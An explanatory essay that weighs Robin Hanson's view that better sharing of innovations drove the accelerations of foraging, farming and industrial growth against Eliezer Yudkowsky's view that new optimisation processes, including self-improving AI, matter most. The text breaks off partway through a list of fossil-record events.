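# Did better ways of sharing innovations cause the great accelerations in economic growth?

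## The accelerations to be explained

Economic growth is the rise in what a population can produce. Through most of human history it was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. At least twice, the rate of growth rose by a very large factor, once after people began to farm about 10,000 years ago and again with the Industrial Revolution of the last few centuries. Scholars still disagree about what caused these accelerations.

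Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that better ways of spreading innovations caused each acceleration (the sharing view). An innovation is any change in behaviour, tools or organisation that works better than what it replaces, whether or not anyone intended it, so both the steam engine and a neater way of chipping flint count. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces the deepest breaks in history to new processes that search for solutions, above all the human brain (the optimisation view). Other writers on growth give a simpler explanation, that more people have more ideas, so growth speeds up as the population rises (the scale view).

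### Three eras of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles at regular intervals. Hanson divides the human past into long periods of exponential growth. He calls them "growth modes", though "growth eras" is a plainer name.

Hanson set out the figures for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* in 2008. During roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the population rose from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million modern humans. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, so each doubling took about 230,000 years, which Hanson rounds to a quarter of a million. Some of those people then settled and farmed, and the farming population doubled about every 900 years. Hanson had earlier used a rounder figure of 1,000 years in Cato Unbound's *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions*. Within the past few centuries, output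 began to double faster and faster, until the doubling time settled near 15 years.

| Era | Quantity | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Population | about 250,000 years | – | about 9 |
| Farming | Population | 900 to 1,000 years | about 250 times | 7 to 7.5 |
| Industry | World output | about 15 years | about 60 times | about 10 by 2008 |

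Each speed-up is the old doubling time divided by the new one. For industry, 900 divided by 15 is 60. For farming, 250,000 divided by 1,000 is 250, and the less rounded figures of 230,000 and 900 give nearly the same answer. The ten industrial doublings include slower ones from before output reached the 15-year pace around 1900. At that pace, ten doublings would take 150 years. Nine doublings multiply a quantity by about 500, seven by 128 and ten by about 1,000, so the eras brought increases of broadly similar size, although the first lasted two million years and the last has lasted a few hundred.

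Hanson explains in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay that Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, that before industry total wealth grew so slowly that population caught up with it and kept most people near subsistence. The number of people was then a fair measure of what people could do. In the last century or so wealth has grown faster than population, so the measure switches to output because a head count would miss most of the change.

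### Where the numbers come from

Nobody counted people or output in 5000 BC, so figures for that period have to be estimated. The economic historian Brad DeLong built the underlying series in 1998 by joining modern statistics of world product to older estimates of population. He inferred income per head from the rate of population growth, assuming that the two rise together linearly at low incomes. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, Hanson was the first to study output over so long a span; earlier writers had used population. In his course notes *WEEK 2* (2026), DeLong still introduces his longest-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

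The evidence is thinnest for the foragers. Hanson discarded DeLong's oldest population figures, which went back to speculations from 1960, and replaced them with two newer estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and about half a million at a date he sets at 750,000 BC. Population doubled about every 220,000 years between those two points, and about every 250,000 years from the second point to 10,000 BC, when about 4 million people were alive. Those rates are close to steady, but three points are consistent with almost any pattern of spurts and collapses between them. Hanson took the two early figures from genetic work by John Hawks and colleagues, who concluded only that they could not reject exponential growth. The remaining fifty or so points all fall within the last 12,000 years, and even there the division into eras is open to doubt, since *On the probability distribution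 of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits the record with a single accelerating curve.

### How the eras fit together

Hanson expressed the eras as a formula in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised in 2000. His first version adds several exponential curves, one for each mode of growth. Every mode is present from the start, but the fast ones begin so small that they make no visible difference until, one after another, they overtake the rest. This is consistent with archaeological evidence that farming populations seem to have grown for several millennia before farming dominated the total, which happens around 4700 BC in the fit.

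The best-fitting sum of exponentials needed four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year term doesn't match any obvious way of life. Hanson suspects it appears only because a plain sum switches too abruptly from farming to industry.

So he tried a more flexible way of combining an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

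C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The number *a* sets how abruptly one mode gives way to the other. If *a* is 1, the formula is the plain sum again, and if *a* is very large, C is whichever mode is bigger. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the growth rates of *x* and *y*, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode. This weight jumps from near zero to near one as soon as *y* overtakes *x* if *a* is large, but rises gradually if *a* is small.

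Three modes were now enough, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. For the change from foraging to farming, *a* was 2.4, and Hanson takes a value above 1 to mean that the new mode mostly replaced the old. This makes sense because farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour. For the change to industry, *a* was only 0.094, which he takes to mean that the two modes complemented each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and farms adopted industrial technology.

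The second transition was still faster in calendar time. On the fitted values, the weight on farming rises from a quarter to three quarters in about 1,200 years, and the weight on industry does so in about 210. But 1,200 years is little more than one farming doubling, while 210 years is more than thirty industrial doublings. Hanson calls the first transition sharp and the second smooth relative to these doubling times.

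The slow blending also explains why this fit gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, although actual output doubled in about 15 years. In the fitted curve, the old and new modes have equal weight in 2020, so output at that point grows at roughly half the new mode's rate and doubles every 12 or 13 years. In Hanson's model, the world was still in the middle of the industrial transition in 2000.

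Both versions miss the data by less than 2 percent on average, against 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve (one whose growth rate rises as the quantity grows), but each has eight adjustable numbers, which is a lot of freedom for a series this rough. Hanson ran a fairer test by refitting them to data that stopped in 1900. The four-term sum then forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The CES version forecast only a 22-fold rise because it dated the transition forty years too late. Growth since 2000 has been slower than either version implied. By Roodman's estimate, world product took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, while the sum implied about 15 years and the CES version about 13.

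### Levels and growth rates

A level effect is a one-off rise in what an economy can produce, while a growth-rate effect is a lasting rise in how fast its output grows. Suppose a farming economy produces 100 units a year and doubles its output every 900 years. An innovation that doubled output to 200 overnight without changing the growth rate would give the economy 900 years' worth of growth at once, but 150 years later output would still be only about 224. If a different innovation left output at 100 initially but cut the doubling time to 15 years, output would match the first case after about 15 years and reach 102,400 after 150 years.

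For a while the two effects can look alike. In the textbook model of growth, a country that starts to save more grows faster for years as it builds up machines and buildings, then returns to its old growth rate with a higher income. So a burst of growth is weak evidence of a new era unless it lasts.

Growth within an era consists of many small level effects. *Intro to Innovation* (Hanson 2008) argues that these should add up to a steady rate because two tendencies roughly cancel: each innovation makes some later ones easier, but people tend to pick the easiest and most valuable ones first. The question is why improvements began to accumulate 250 times faster after one transition and 60 times faster after another.

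A meta-innovation is an innovation that changes how fast other innovations are found or spread. Hanson (2008), in *Meta is max*, attributes the great accelerations to meta-innovations. He writes that the first farmers and the first industrialists were not much better at producing things than their immediate ancestors, but were "just better at getting better faster". On this account, the meta-innovations raised output only slightly at first, and nearly all of their effect was on the growth rate.

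### Inventing, sharing and adopting

An innovation adds to growth only after someone invents it, others obtain it, and they use it. Hybrid corn in the American Midwest is the classic example. Breeders developed the seed, dealers and neighbours spread it, and each farmer decided whether to plant it. The economist Zvi Griliches showed in 1957 that hybrid corn's share of the acreage followed an S-shaped curve. It rose slowly while a few early users planted it, then quickly, then slowly again as the last farmers took it up.

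Sharing, or diffusion, is the spread of an innovation from whoever first has it to others who can use it. It can happen through inheritance, copying, teaching, trade, writing or the transfer of devices, and the recipients need not understand how the innovation works. A farmer who buys improved seed benefits from the breeder's work without knowing any genetics.

Hearing of an innovation is often not enough to make people adopt it. Hanson's *Diffusion By Learning* discusses research that separates adoption through mere contact, adoption to conform, and adoption after seeing good results among earlier users. The hybrid corn record is consistent with the third. Hanson had watched prediction markets (markets that pay out according to future events) spread slowly through companies, and he similarly concluded that people believe an innovation works once they have seen it work in a situation like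 their own.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) estimates an average adoption lag of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. The lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 for those from after 2000. Even after adopting the technologies, developing economies used them about half as intensively as advanced ones.

On the sharing view, the decisive change in this chain is in how innovations spread, while on the optimisation view it is in how minds or other processes come up with them. The two are hard to separate in practice because wider sharing also creates more inventors, since most small improvements, as Hanson points out in IEEE Spectrum, come from people who build and use a thing.

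### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over these matters from June to December 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the main exchange. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving its own capabilities very quickly. They mainly debated whether a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world in a short time, and they used history as evidence. They disagreed even on which events to compare. Hanson counted animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied that this was "the wrong list", because farming "sets too low a standard".

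They met again in 2011 for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than the first movers in farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for the motion and Hanson against. Before the debate, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40. Afterwards it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32, but Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, thought the shift probably meant little.

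The exchange addresses two questions that call for different evidence. The first is what caused growth to accelerate in the past. The second is whether a single new capability could cause a sudden jump in future, and who would gain from it. Better sharing might have caused every past acceleration, and the next could still come from a new kind of mind. The human brain might also have been the greatest break of all without making another like it any more likely. Hanson's own forecast of a further era, in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), relies on the timing and size of past transitions and needs no theory of their cause. He discusses causes only when he asks how unequal the gains would be. "Jump" can also mean two things. Farming and industry were discontinuities, or breaks from the earlier trend, in the world's growth rate, while the 2011 motion was about a discontinuity in the level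 of power that one group holds over everyone else.

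## The case that better sharing caused each acceleration

Hanson's argument starts with the long periods of steady growth between accelerations. A tractor has thousands of parts, and each part may rely on dozens of technologies. Even a spectacular gain in one part usually improves the whole only a little, and each further gain in that part adds less. Hanson's example in IEEE Spectrum was the personal computer, whose power for the price doubled every couple of years while people writing documents on it noticed only a small improvement. An economy combines many such systems, and some part of it is always improving, so total output rises smoothly. The world economy has the most parts, so its output should rise most smoothly. Hanson found this pattern in the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world output from 1950 to 2003. Technology changed enormously in those years, but no particular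 invention had much visible effect on growth.

If ordinary innovations only keep growth at its usual rate, a 60-fold rise in that rate needs a special cause. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation* (2022), Hanson says that innovation is smooth but meta-innovation is "very lumpy". Growth rates barely changed within each era, so he infers that almost no net meta-innovation happened for most of history. Then, at least four times, a lot of it arrived at once. Each of these transitions took less time than the economy had taken to double in the era before. He takes this as a sign that one final change set off each transition, perhaps after several others had prepared the way.

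That standard of speed is loose. The forager population took about 250,000 years to double, so a transition could meet the standard and still last fifty times as long as recorded history. The change to farming took only a few millennia, but even that is long enough for several unrelated changes to add up. Hanson acknowledges that many things changed together in each transition, and says the problem is to pick out the change that made the others possible.

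*Intro to Innovation* describes meta-innovations as structures that are better at encouraging and testing innovations locally and then distributing the best ones widely. A meta-innovation could therefore speed up growth through better testing instead of better sharing, so the view that better sharing caused the accelerations is narrower than the view that meta-innovations did. Hanson stated the sharing view most fully in 2022, when he wrote that all four accelerations seem due to "better ways to diffuse, as opposed to create, innovations".

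| Acceleration | What spread innovations faster | Rise in growth rate | Hanson's confidence in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Reproduction under natural selection | from zero | "clearly" |
| Humans | Copying other people's behaviour | about 120 times | "somewhat clearly" |
| Farming | A connected network of travel, trade and conquest | about 240 times | "plausibly, though hardly surely" |
| Industry | Long-distance networks of scientific experts | about 60 times | "the least certain" |

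Hanson finds it odd that the oldest transitions are the best understood. The data are much better for the recent ones, but he is probably more confident about the older ones because they have fewer rival explanations. Natural selection has no serious competitor as the source of biological innovation, while scholars have proposed many causes for the Industrial Revolution.

### Natural selection

Natural selection spreads innovations by reproduction. An animal born with slightly better eyesight tends to leave more offspring, some of which inherit the improvement, and over many generations it can spread to the whole species. Before any such process existed, innovations could not accumulate, so Hanson puts the earlier rate of innovation at essentially zero.

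This case supports the sharing view less than his word "clearly" suggests. Natural selection did start the accumulation of biological innovations, but it creates innovations as well as spreading them. A reader objected in a comment on the 2022 post that copying introduces small variations and selection keeps the useful ones, so discovery and spread are "tied together". Biological innovations could not accumulate without both new variations and inheritance to pass them on.

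The growth rate for this era is also an awkward fit. Hanson uses the size of the largest animal brain, which doubled about every 30 million years over the last half billion years. In his growth paper, he derived a similar figure from two fossil trends. The mass of the largest animal doubled every 70 million years, and the ratio of brain volume to the 2/3 power of body volume doubled every 50 million. Total brain size therefore grew by 1/50 + (2/3)/70 doublings per million years, or one doubling every 34 million years. The 120-fold acceleration at the arrival of humans comes from comparing this growth in brain size with growth in population, and Hanson cautions in the paper that the two are not directly comparable.

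In 2008, Hanson's list of great breaks began with animal brains, which are hard to describe as a way of spreading anything between animals. In 2022 he replaced them with natural selection, which is far older. *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), his blog post replying to Yudkowsky, dates the first cells to 3.8 billion years ago. Hanson allows that other meta-innovations may have come between life and culture, where the data are sparse. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, another of his posts, describes an era of growing genomes before the era of growing brains. If growth sped up between those two eras, the list of four leaves out an acceleration that Hanson has not explained by better sharing.

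### Culture

Unlike genes, which pass from parent to child, a useful behaviour can spread to anyone who watches and copies it. In *A History Of Foom* (2013), Hanson says the most immediate reason that humans grew faster than other animals was culture, by which he means a strong ability to copy others reliably. He thinks a strong capacity for ritual was clearly important to culture. Language, cooking, wide travel and large bands on good terms with their neighbours also helped, but he is less sure that any of them was essential. Chimpanzees copy one another better than most animals do, but not well enough to sustain growth.

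A modest improvement in copying could make such a large difference if culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, as Hanson proposed in *Debating Yudkowsky*. Language made human culture more precise and portable, while free hands and wide ranges gave people more use for it.

Better copying could push a group past the threshold at which know-how starts to accumulate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each generation devises new techniques worth 1 percent of what it already knows. If imperfect copying loses 2 percent in the same time, know-how shrinks until people have only what they can work out for themselves. If copying loses only half a percent, know-how grows by about half a percent per generation. A group that crosses the threshold is hardly more capable than its neighbours at first, but the gap widens for as long as the growth lasts.

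Hanson came to this explanation gradually. In 2008 he wrote that he didn't know enough about the first humans to comment. By 2011 he was calling the accumulation of insights through culture "the key human advantage", and in 2022 he was fairly confident of it. Yudkowsky gives more weight to the brain that does the copying and considers inventions such as writing and science shallow by comparison.

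### Farming

Hanson has given three explanations for farming. In 2008 he attributed it to a "scale effect in the accumulation of innovations". In his account, foragers slowly learned to manage plants and animals, until they knew enough to stay in one place and live off the plants nearby. Sharing has no special role in this account. It gives a reason why farming began when it did, but it doesn't explain why farmers then improved their methods so much faster than foragers had.

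In *A History Of Foom*, Hanson writes that the population of farmers grew because innovations in domestication accumulated, and that these accumulated quickly because seeds and animals could travel along long-range trade routes. Farming made the routes possible because farmers stayed in one place, where traders could find them, and could make more use of heavy equipment. They also lived closer together, which shortened the distances.

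Hanson thinks the most important advantage came from the seeds and animals themselves. A forager who wanted a neighbour's hunting technique had to watch it closely and practise it, and it might be useless where the animals were different. A bag of improved seed already contained the result of generations of selection. Seeds and animals were also useful in a fairly wide range of environments. *Intro to Innovation* says that an innovation's value depends on its context, so one that works in many contexts can spread more widely.

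In 2022 Hanson shifted the emphasis from the goods to the network. He suggested that denser and more settled populations had turned a disconnected set of communities into a fully connected one, linked by long-distance travel, trade and conquest. Such a change can be abrupt even when density rises slowly. In the simplest mathematical model of a network, where links form at random, almost all connected groups stay small while the average member has fewer than one link. Soon after the average passes one, a single group includes a large share of the members. Once communities passed that point, a better variety of wheat could eventually reach most of a continent instead of staying in its own valley.

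The three explanations can be combined. Accumulated know-how could have made settled life possible, settlement could have made the trade routes possible, and the routes could have raised the growth rate. But then the routes fail Hanson's own test, which looks for the change that enabled all the others, because farming came first and enabled the routes. The sharing view can still hold in a weaker form, in which farming alone would have raised output only once and the spread of its products made the growth last.

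### Industry

Hanson's earliest version of the sharing idea concerned industry. Because new modes of growth in his model start small inside the old economy, he looked for activities that had grown at the modern pace before the whole economy did. The number of scientific journals fitted well, having doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

He concluded, "though only weakly", that the new mode might be scientific knowledge evolving and spreading through networks of specialists. The older mode would then be the spread of seeds and artefacts among less specialised people. The match with journals is suggestive, but other measures of science grew at different rates. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so a search through such measures was likely to turn up one that doubled about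 every 15 years. Counting journals also doesn't separate sharing from discovery, because scientists who discover more need more journals.

By 2008 he was guessing that networks of "science-like specialists" were the key. He rejected the idea that a scientific way of thinking had been enough, since it had appeared in many times and places and wasn't particularly useful by itself. He thought the networks could form only once the economy reached a critical scale and density. Population therefore matters in the sharing view, because a larger economy can support connections that a smaller one can't.

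*A History Of Foom* describes how the specialists might have raised output. Hanson places the first burst of productivity in farming, where machines contributed little. "Amateur scientist" farmers ran many small trials to find what worked best on their own land. They shared the results with farmers elsewhere who grew similar crops in similar conditions, through meetings and publications like those of scientific societies. These reports could travel much faster than seeds and animals could.

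Machines suited these networks even better than crops did. A steam engine works much the same anywhere, while a plough that works well in one county may do poorly on different soil. An improved valve also moves with the engine it is built into. In the 2013 account, industry therefore had the same two advantages as farming. Its innovations came inside things that people could move, and they depended little on local conditions.

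However, the farmers in this story were experimenting as well as sharing. If they ran more trials than earlier generations had, part of the acceleration came from finding innovations faster. Hanson would need evidence that the number or quality of trials changed much less than the speed at which results spread, and his post includes none.

In 2022 he was more tentative, and his "bet" was the rise of science in Europe, by which he meant long-distance networks of experts who shared techniques through mathematics and Latin. He added that fashion and "noble aspirations" had strengthened these networks. He trusts this explanation the least of the four.

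### What the pattern implies about brains

In 2011 Hanson drew a conclusion about the human mind from this history. He was arguing against Yudkowsky's belief that powerful insights into the architecture of thinking remain undiscovered. Architecture here means the most general features of how a mind works, as against its content, the many separate things it knows. The argument in *Debating Yudkowsky* runs as follows:

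1. Whatever first appeared in humans did not immediately let them support a larger population. It only made their capacity to do so grow faster, and the same was true of farming and industry.
2. The key to all these changes seems to be better ways of spreading innovations.
3. Therefore any gains in the architecture of the human brain must have worked mainly by helping innovations to spread.

The conclusion is compatible with a change in the human brain, even a large one. On this view, the change helped mainly through copying and communication, and a better general ability to solve problems was at most a minor part of the benefit.

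The population record is too thin to establish the claim about the first humans. If their new abilities had immediately doubled the population from 10,000 to 20,000, it would still have had to grow 200-fold to reach 4 million. That is between seven and eight doublings in two million years, or one about every 260,000 years instead of every 230,000. The population estimates are too rough to detect that difference.

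A larger problem is that faster invention would produce the same growth pattern as faster sharing. Both would raise the growth rate without raising output at once. In the example of the copying threshold, a group adds 1 percent to its know-how per generation through invention and loses 2 percent through poor copying. It can reach growth of half a percent either by cutting the loss to half a percent or by raising its rate of invention to 2.5 percent. So the distinction between levels and growth rates cannot by itself show that sharing was the cause.

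Inferring a cause from this pattern therefore depends on the separate accounts of farming and industry, which give Hanson some support. The first farmers and the first industrialists had essentially the same brains as their recent ancestors, so a new brain architecture can't explain why growth sped up. Hanson says the same of science, which he thinks needed enough people and enough communication but "no brain architecture changes". If two of the three human accelerations happened without better brains, it is reasonable to ask whether the other one needed them.

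But the arrival of humans is the one transition in which brains did change, so it may not resemble the others. Hanson wants to apply an explanation drawn from farming and industry to the case where it is least reliable. Direct evidence on how humans and other apes learn is much more relevant than the growth record.

### A fifth meta-innovation

Hanson used the same history to predict in 2022 that at least one more great burst of meta-innovation will come within about ten doublings of world output, or roughly 150 years. A single key change would appear, and within a decade the growth rate would rise by a factor of 60 or more. The economy would then double every few weeks to a few months. This range comes from applying the past speed-ups to the current doubling time of about 15 years, which is three months when divided by 60 and about three weeks when divided by 240.

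The date depends on assuming that growth eras last for similar numbers of doublings. Hanson puts the past range at roughly seven to twenty. Industry had doubled output about ten times by 2008, so ten more doublings would reach the top of that range. He had written in IEEE Spectrum that the world seemed "already overdue" for a transition if industry resembled foraging and farming, and that a comparison with the growth of brains pointed to about 2075. The deadline he set in 2022 falls about a century after that. Because there are so few past eras to compare, the range is too wide for the forecast to be proved wrong soon.

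The sharing view also leads Hanson to expect that the next burst will come from some faster way to spread innovations, though he says he doesn't know what it would be. His suggestions include a new kind of language, direct transfer of brain states, better economic incentives for diffusion and new forms of social organisation. In 2013 he had also mentioned prediction markets and decision markets (markets in which people bet on what would follow from a choice), which could help people learn where particular innovations are likely to be useful.

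Hanson is "quite confident" that diffusion is nowhere near its fundamental limits, and says he has watched a lot of it up close. The 15-year average lag that Fink and colleagues found for recent technologies leaves room to improve, and a 60-fold cut would bring it down to three months. Faster communication alone would not be enough, because people would also have to build equipment, retrain and reorganise about that quickly. Hanson lists sex, language, writing and electronic computing as plausible past candidates for causing an acceleration that didn't change the growth rate when they arrived, and thinks they may have been necessary preparation for later changes.

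### The problem of emulated brains

Hanson's best-known scenario for faster growth fits this pattern badly. It involves whole brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, built from scans detailed enough for the model to behave as the original person would. He developed the idea at length in his book *The Age of Em*. In IEEE Spectrum he had given three reasons why an economy of such workers would grow much faster than today's:

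- Factories could make new workers far more quickly than people can raise and educate children, which might double or quadruple the growth rate.
- The cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of making workers would fall at that faster rate too.
- As the economy sped up, people would use more computers and spend more on developing them, which would make computers improve faster still.

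All three concern the supply of labour and the cost of the machines that provide it, not better ways to spread innovations. Hanson noticed this in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation*. He still finds the scenario plausible, but he calls the mismatch his "main doubt" about it, because growth of this kind would depart greatly from the earlier trend. He adds that he may be wrong.

Emulations could spread some innovations very well. The IEEE Spectrum article describes employers training a few emulations intensively and then making many copies of the best. Like a bag of improved seed, a copied mind would carry a skill to a new place without anyone there having to learn it. In 2013 Hanson listed emulation among the possible new ways of sharing for this reason. Copying would also remove the years one person spends teaching another, a major delay in the spread of difficult skills.

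Even so, Hanson's forecast of rapid growth doesn't depend on this advantage. If the three reasons in the article are sound, growth could accelerate enormously even if innovations spread no faster than before. The sharing view would then describe past accelerations without setting a condition for future ones. But if a great acceleration requires better sharing, Hanson needs to show that copying trained minds would supply most of the extra growth, and he has not done so in these writings.

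In his later post *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson leaves the question open. He repeats that humans have accumulated abilities mostly through culture and have innovated at an increasing rate, but he doesn't give diffusion as the reason. He attributes the far faster change in technology, work and business over the last few centuries to "strong capitalist selection pressures". Such competition can spread good methods, because firms that use them expand and others imitate those firms. But it also eliminates bad methods and rewards the search for new ones, so sharing plays a smaller part in this account of industry than in his 2022 bet on networks of experts.

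## The case that new optimisation processes matter most

Yudkowsky's account of history is about where good designs come from. The parts of a car can be put together in an enormous number of ways, but almost none of the results could carry a passenger. An optimisation process is anything that searches possible designs and keeps the better ones, so it finds working arrangements that chance would almost never produce. Natural selection is one such process, because variants that reproduce better become more common, and a human engineer is another.

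In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky later collected as a book, Yudkowsky separates the process that does the searching from the things it produces. A cat is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it, but a better cat does not make the cycle work any better, so Yudkowsky calls the cycle "protected". He thinks the human brain has been protected in the same way. People built up science and technology with much the same brains as the first farmers had, and progress accelerated because each discovery made others easier.

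### The ranking of changes

Hanson summarised this view in *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism* as a ranking of changes, from the most important to the least:

1. A new dominant search process. Natural selection was the first, and human brains with culture were the second. An AI able to redesign itself would be the third.
2. An improvement to the existing process. Cells and sex improved natural selection, and writing and science improved human thinking.
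3. A single invention that opens the way to others, such as farming.

Sex mattered more than most biological innovations because it added a step to natural selection. When two parents' genes recombine, useful mutations that arose in different animals can come together in one descendant.

The top rank does not include the brains of other animals. A beaver builds dams and a bee builds hives, but neither could work out how to build what the other does, because natural selection supplied both designs. Most of what an animal learns is also lost when it dies. Human brains can design a huge range of things, and people pass on their skills through language and writing. Passing on skills this way is a form of innovation sharing. So the break that Yudkowsky considers the greatest since the start of life includes what Hanson considers its main cause, and they disagree about how much of the credit belongs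 to the brain.

Yudkowsky puts the brain above science because science is a set of instructions that only a human brain can follow. Telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve nothing. He adds that all the self-help books of the twentieth century could not turn an ordinary person into Einstein, although the genetic differences between the two are minor. These examples show that science depends on the brain, but not which of the two did more for growth. People had modern brains for tens of thousands of years while their numbers rose very slowly.

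### Cascades, cycles and insight

A change that ranks low can still have large effects. Yudkowsky divides the speed of progress into three factors: how many better designs lie close to the current ones, how many resources the search has, and how efficiently it uses them. Farming mainly added resources by supporting perhaps a hundred times as many people. He doubts that this produced a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially before writing was invented.

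He guesses that the speed of natural selection rises only with the logarithm of the population, until every useful mutation within reach is already occurring. By that rule, a species that grew from 1,000 to 100,000 animals would adapt only about 67 percent faster. He admits that he was estimating by eye and suggests that biologists could test the rule in a laboratory.

Progress can also jump while the power of the search stays the same. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes three ways this happens.

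In a cascade, one development leads to a different one. Farmers stayed in one place and traded with the same people repeatedly, which led to debts, then records of debts, and eventually writing. Their surpluses also supported cities and specialists. Yudkowsky suspects that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject contributes more than a hundred farmers who think about it now and then.

A cycle repeats the same step, using each round's output as the next round's input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, and grows if each causes more than one. Fermi's reactor reached an average of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction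 would have died out. The threshold in copying, above which a group's know-how starts to accumulate, works the same way, so the existence of thresholds favours neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson.

An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Newton's calculus, for example, made many problems in physics routine. Insights often lead to other insights, but they don't form a regular cycle, because nobody can repeat Newton's steps to get a calculus twice as powerful.

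### Recursion

Recursion, in Yudkowsky's sense, begins when a process works on its own design. Suppose programmers ask an AI system to find a better way to store and retrieve memories. If it finds one, it can put the new method into its own code and use its better memory on the next problem. The system would then be improving its own design, as natural selection improved the design of the human brain.

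He explains the effect on growth with a bond. If a bond pays $10 a year and its owner spends the money, the owner has received $30 after three years. The total *y* rises in a straight line with time *t*, at *m* dollars a year:

y = m·t

If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, the income rises with the amount already accumulated. The speed at which *y* grows, which mathematicians write as dy/dt, is then proportional to *y*:

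dy/dt = m·y

Here *m* is an interest rate, and the solution is exponential growth. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky describes an investor with $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent who reinvests 80 percent of the interest. The investment grows by 4 percent a year and reaches about $711,000 after 50 years. An investor who spent all the interest would still have $100,000.

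The general version replaces y = f(t), where progress depends on how long an unchanging process has been at work, with dy/dt = f(y), where the speed of progress depends on how much there has already been. Yudkowsky accepts that people have long used knowledge and wealth to produce more of both, but they could not use the gains to build better brains. He thinks roughly constant natural selection improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace, and roughly constant brains then improved technology exponentially or a little faster. With a self-improving AI, better technology would also improve the intelligence that produces it, so he expects its growth to differ from everything before it.

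A single reinvestment is not enough for this. Yudkowsky's test is to imagine a gift from outside and ask whether it would raise the later rate of progress. He guesses that if Intel's engineers had received computers from ten years in the future, but not the knowledge of how to make them, the doubling time of chip performance would have fallen only from 18 months to about 17.

The result would be different if the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed. The first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the next 4.5, so growth would be hyperbolic and speed would in theory become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky uses this scenario to show how much a strong feedback loop changes a growth curve. He does not believe the scenario itself, because physical limits would intervene and it leaves out smarter minds.

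Recursion can also stall. A compiler translates programs into a form a computer can run, and some compilers also make them faster. Yudkowsky imagines one that makes itself 20 percent faster and uses the time it saves to find further improvements. If each gain is a fifth of the one before, the compiler is 24 percent faster after the second round and 24.8 percent after the third, and never gets beyond 25 percent. A real program, EURISKO, got further. Douglas Lenat wrote it in the 1980s with rules for solving problems and rules for improving its rules. It became champion of a war game without having played a human before, but its improvements soon stopped leading to others, even with Lenat's help.

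Yudkowsky concluded in 2008 that a self-improving AI should either stall or explode, because only an exact law of diminishing returns would keep it between the two. The simplest equations don't support this. If dy/dt equals *y* to some power, a power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth and any higher power gives hyperbolic growth. But every power between 0 and 1 gives an outcome between stalling and exploding, in which growth continues forever at a falling percentage rate. With a power of one half, *y* can grow as t²/4. Yudkowsky himself says that such equations can't describe a real self-improving AI, so his forecast has to rest on evidence about how much each improvement helps with the next.

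In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment and treats its size as an open question. If the returns are low, AI improves a little and levels off. If they are moderate, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, which is roughly the view he attributes to Hanson. If they are high, the first system to pass the threshold improves itself very quickly.

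His main evidence for high returns is the speed of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains were apparently not becoming drastically harder to find. This assumes that selection for better brains was about equally strong throughout. Yudkowsky himself suggested in 2008 that it may have intensified over the last few million years, in which case each step could have become harder without taking longer.

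He also objects to the claim that humanity has been improving itself recursively since it began to farm, because inventing farming did not rewrite anyone's brain. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" more broadly, applying it to AI research even where humans still do almost all of the work. On that definition, recursion comes in degrees, and the move from ordinary technical progress to self-improving AI could be gradual.

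### Hanson's test against history

Hanson thought that if Yudkowsky's ranking was right, growth should have increased most with natural selection and human culture, much less with cells, sex, writing and science, and even less with the rest.

He first compared the ranking with the most dramatic events in the fossil record. One source listed five:

- the first cells, 3.8 billion years ago
- bacteria-like cells in filaments, 3.5 billion years ago
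- single cells with a nucleus, 1.8 billion years ago
- organisms with nuclei that reproduced sexually, 1.1 billion years ago
- animals with many cells, 0.6 billion years ago

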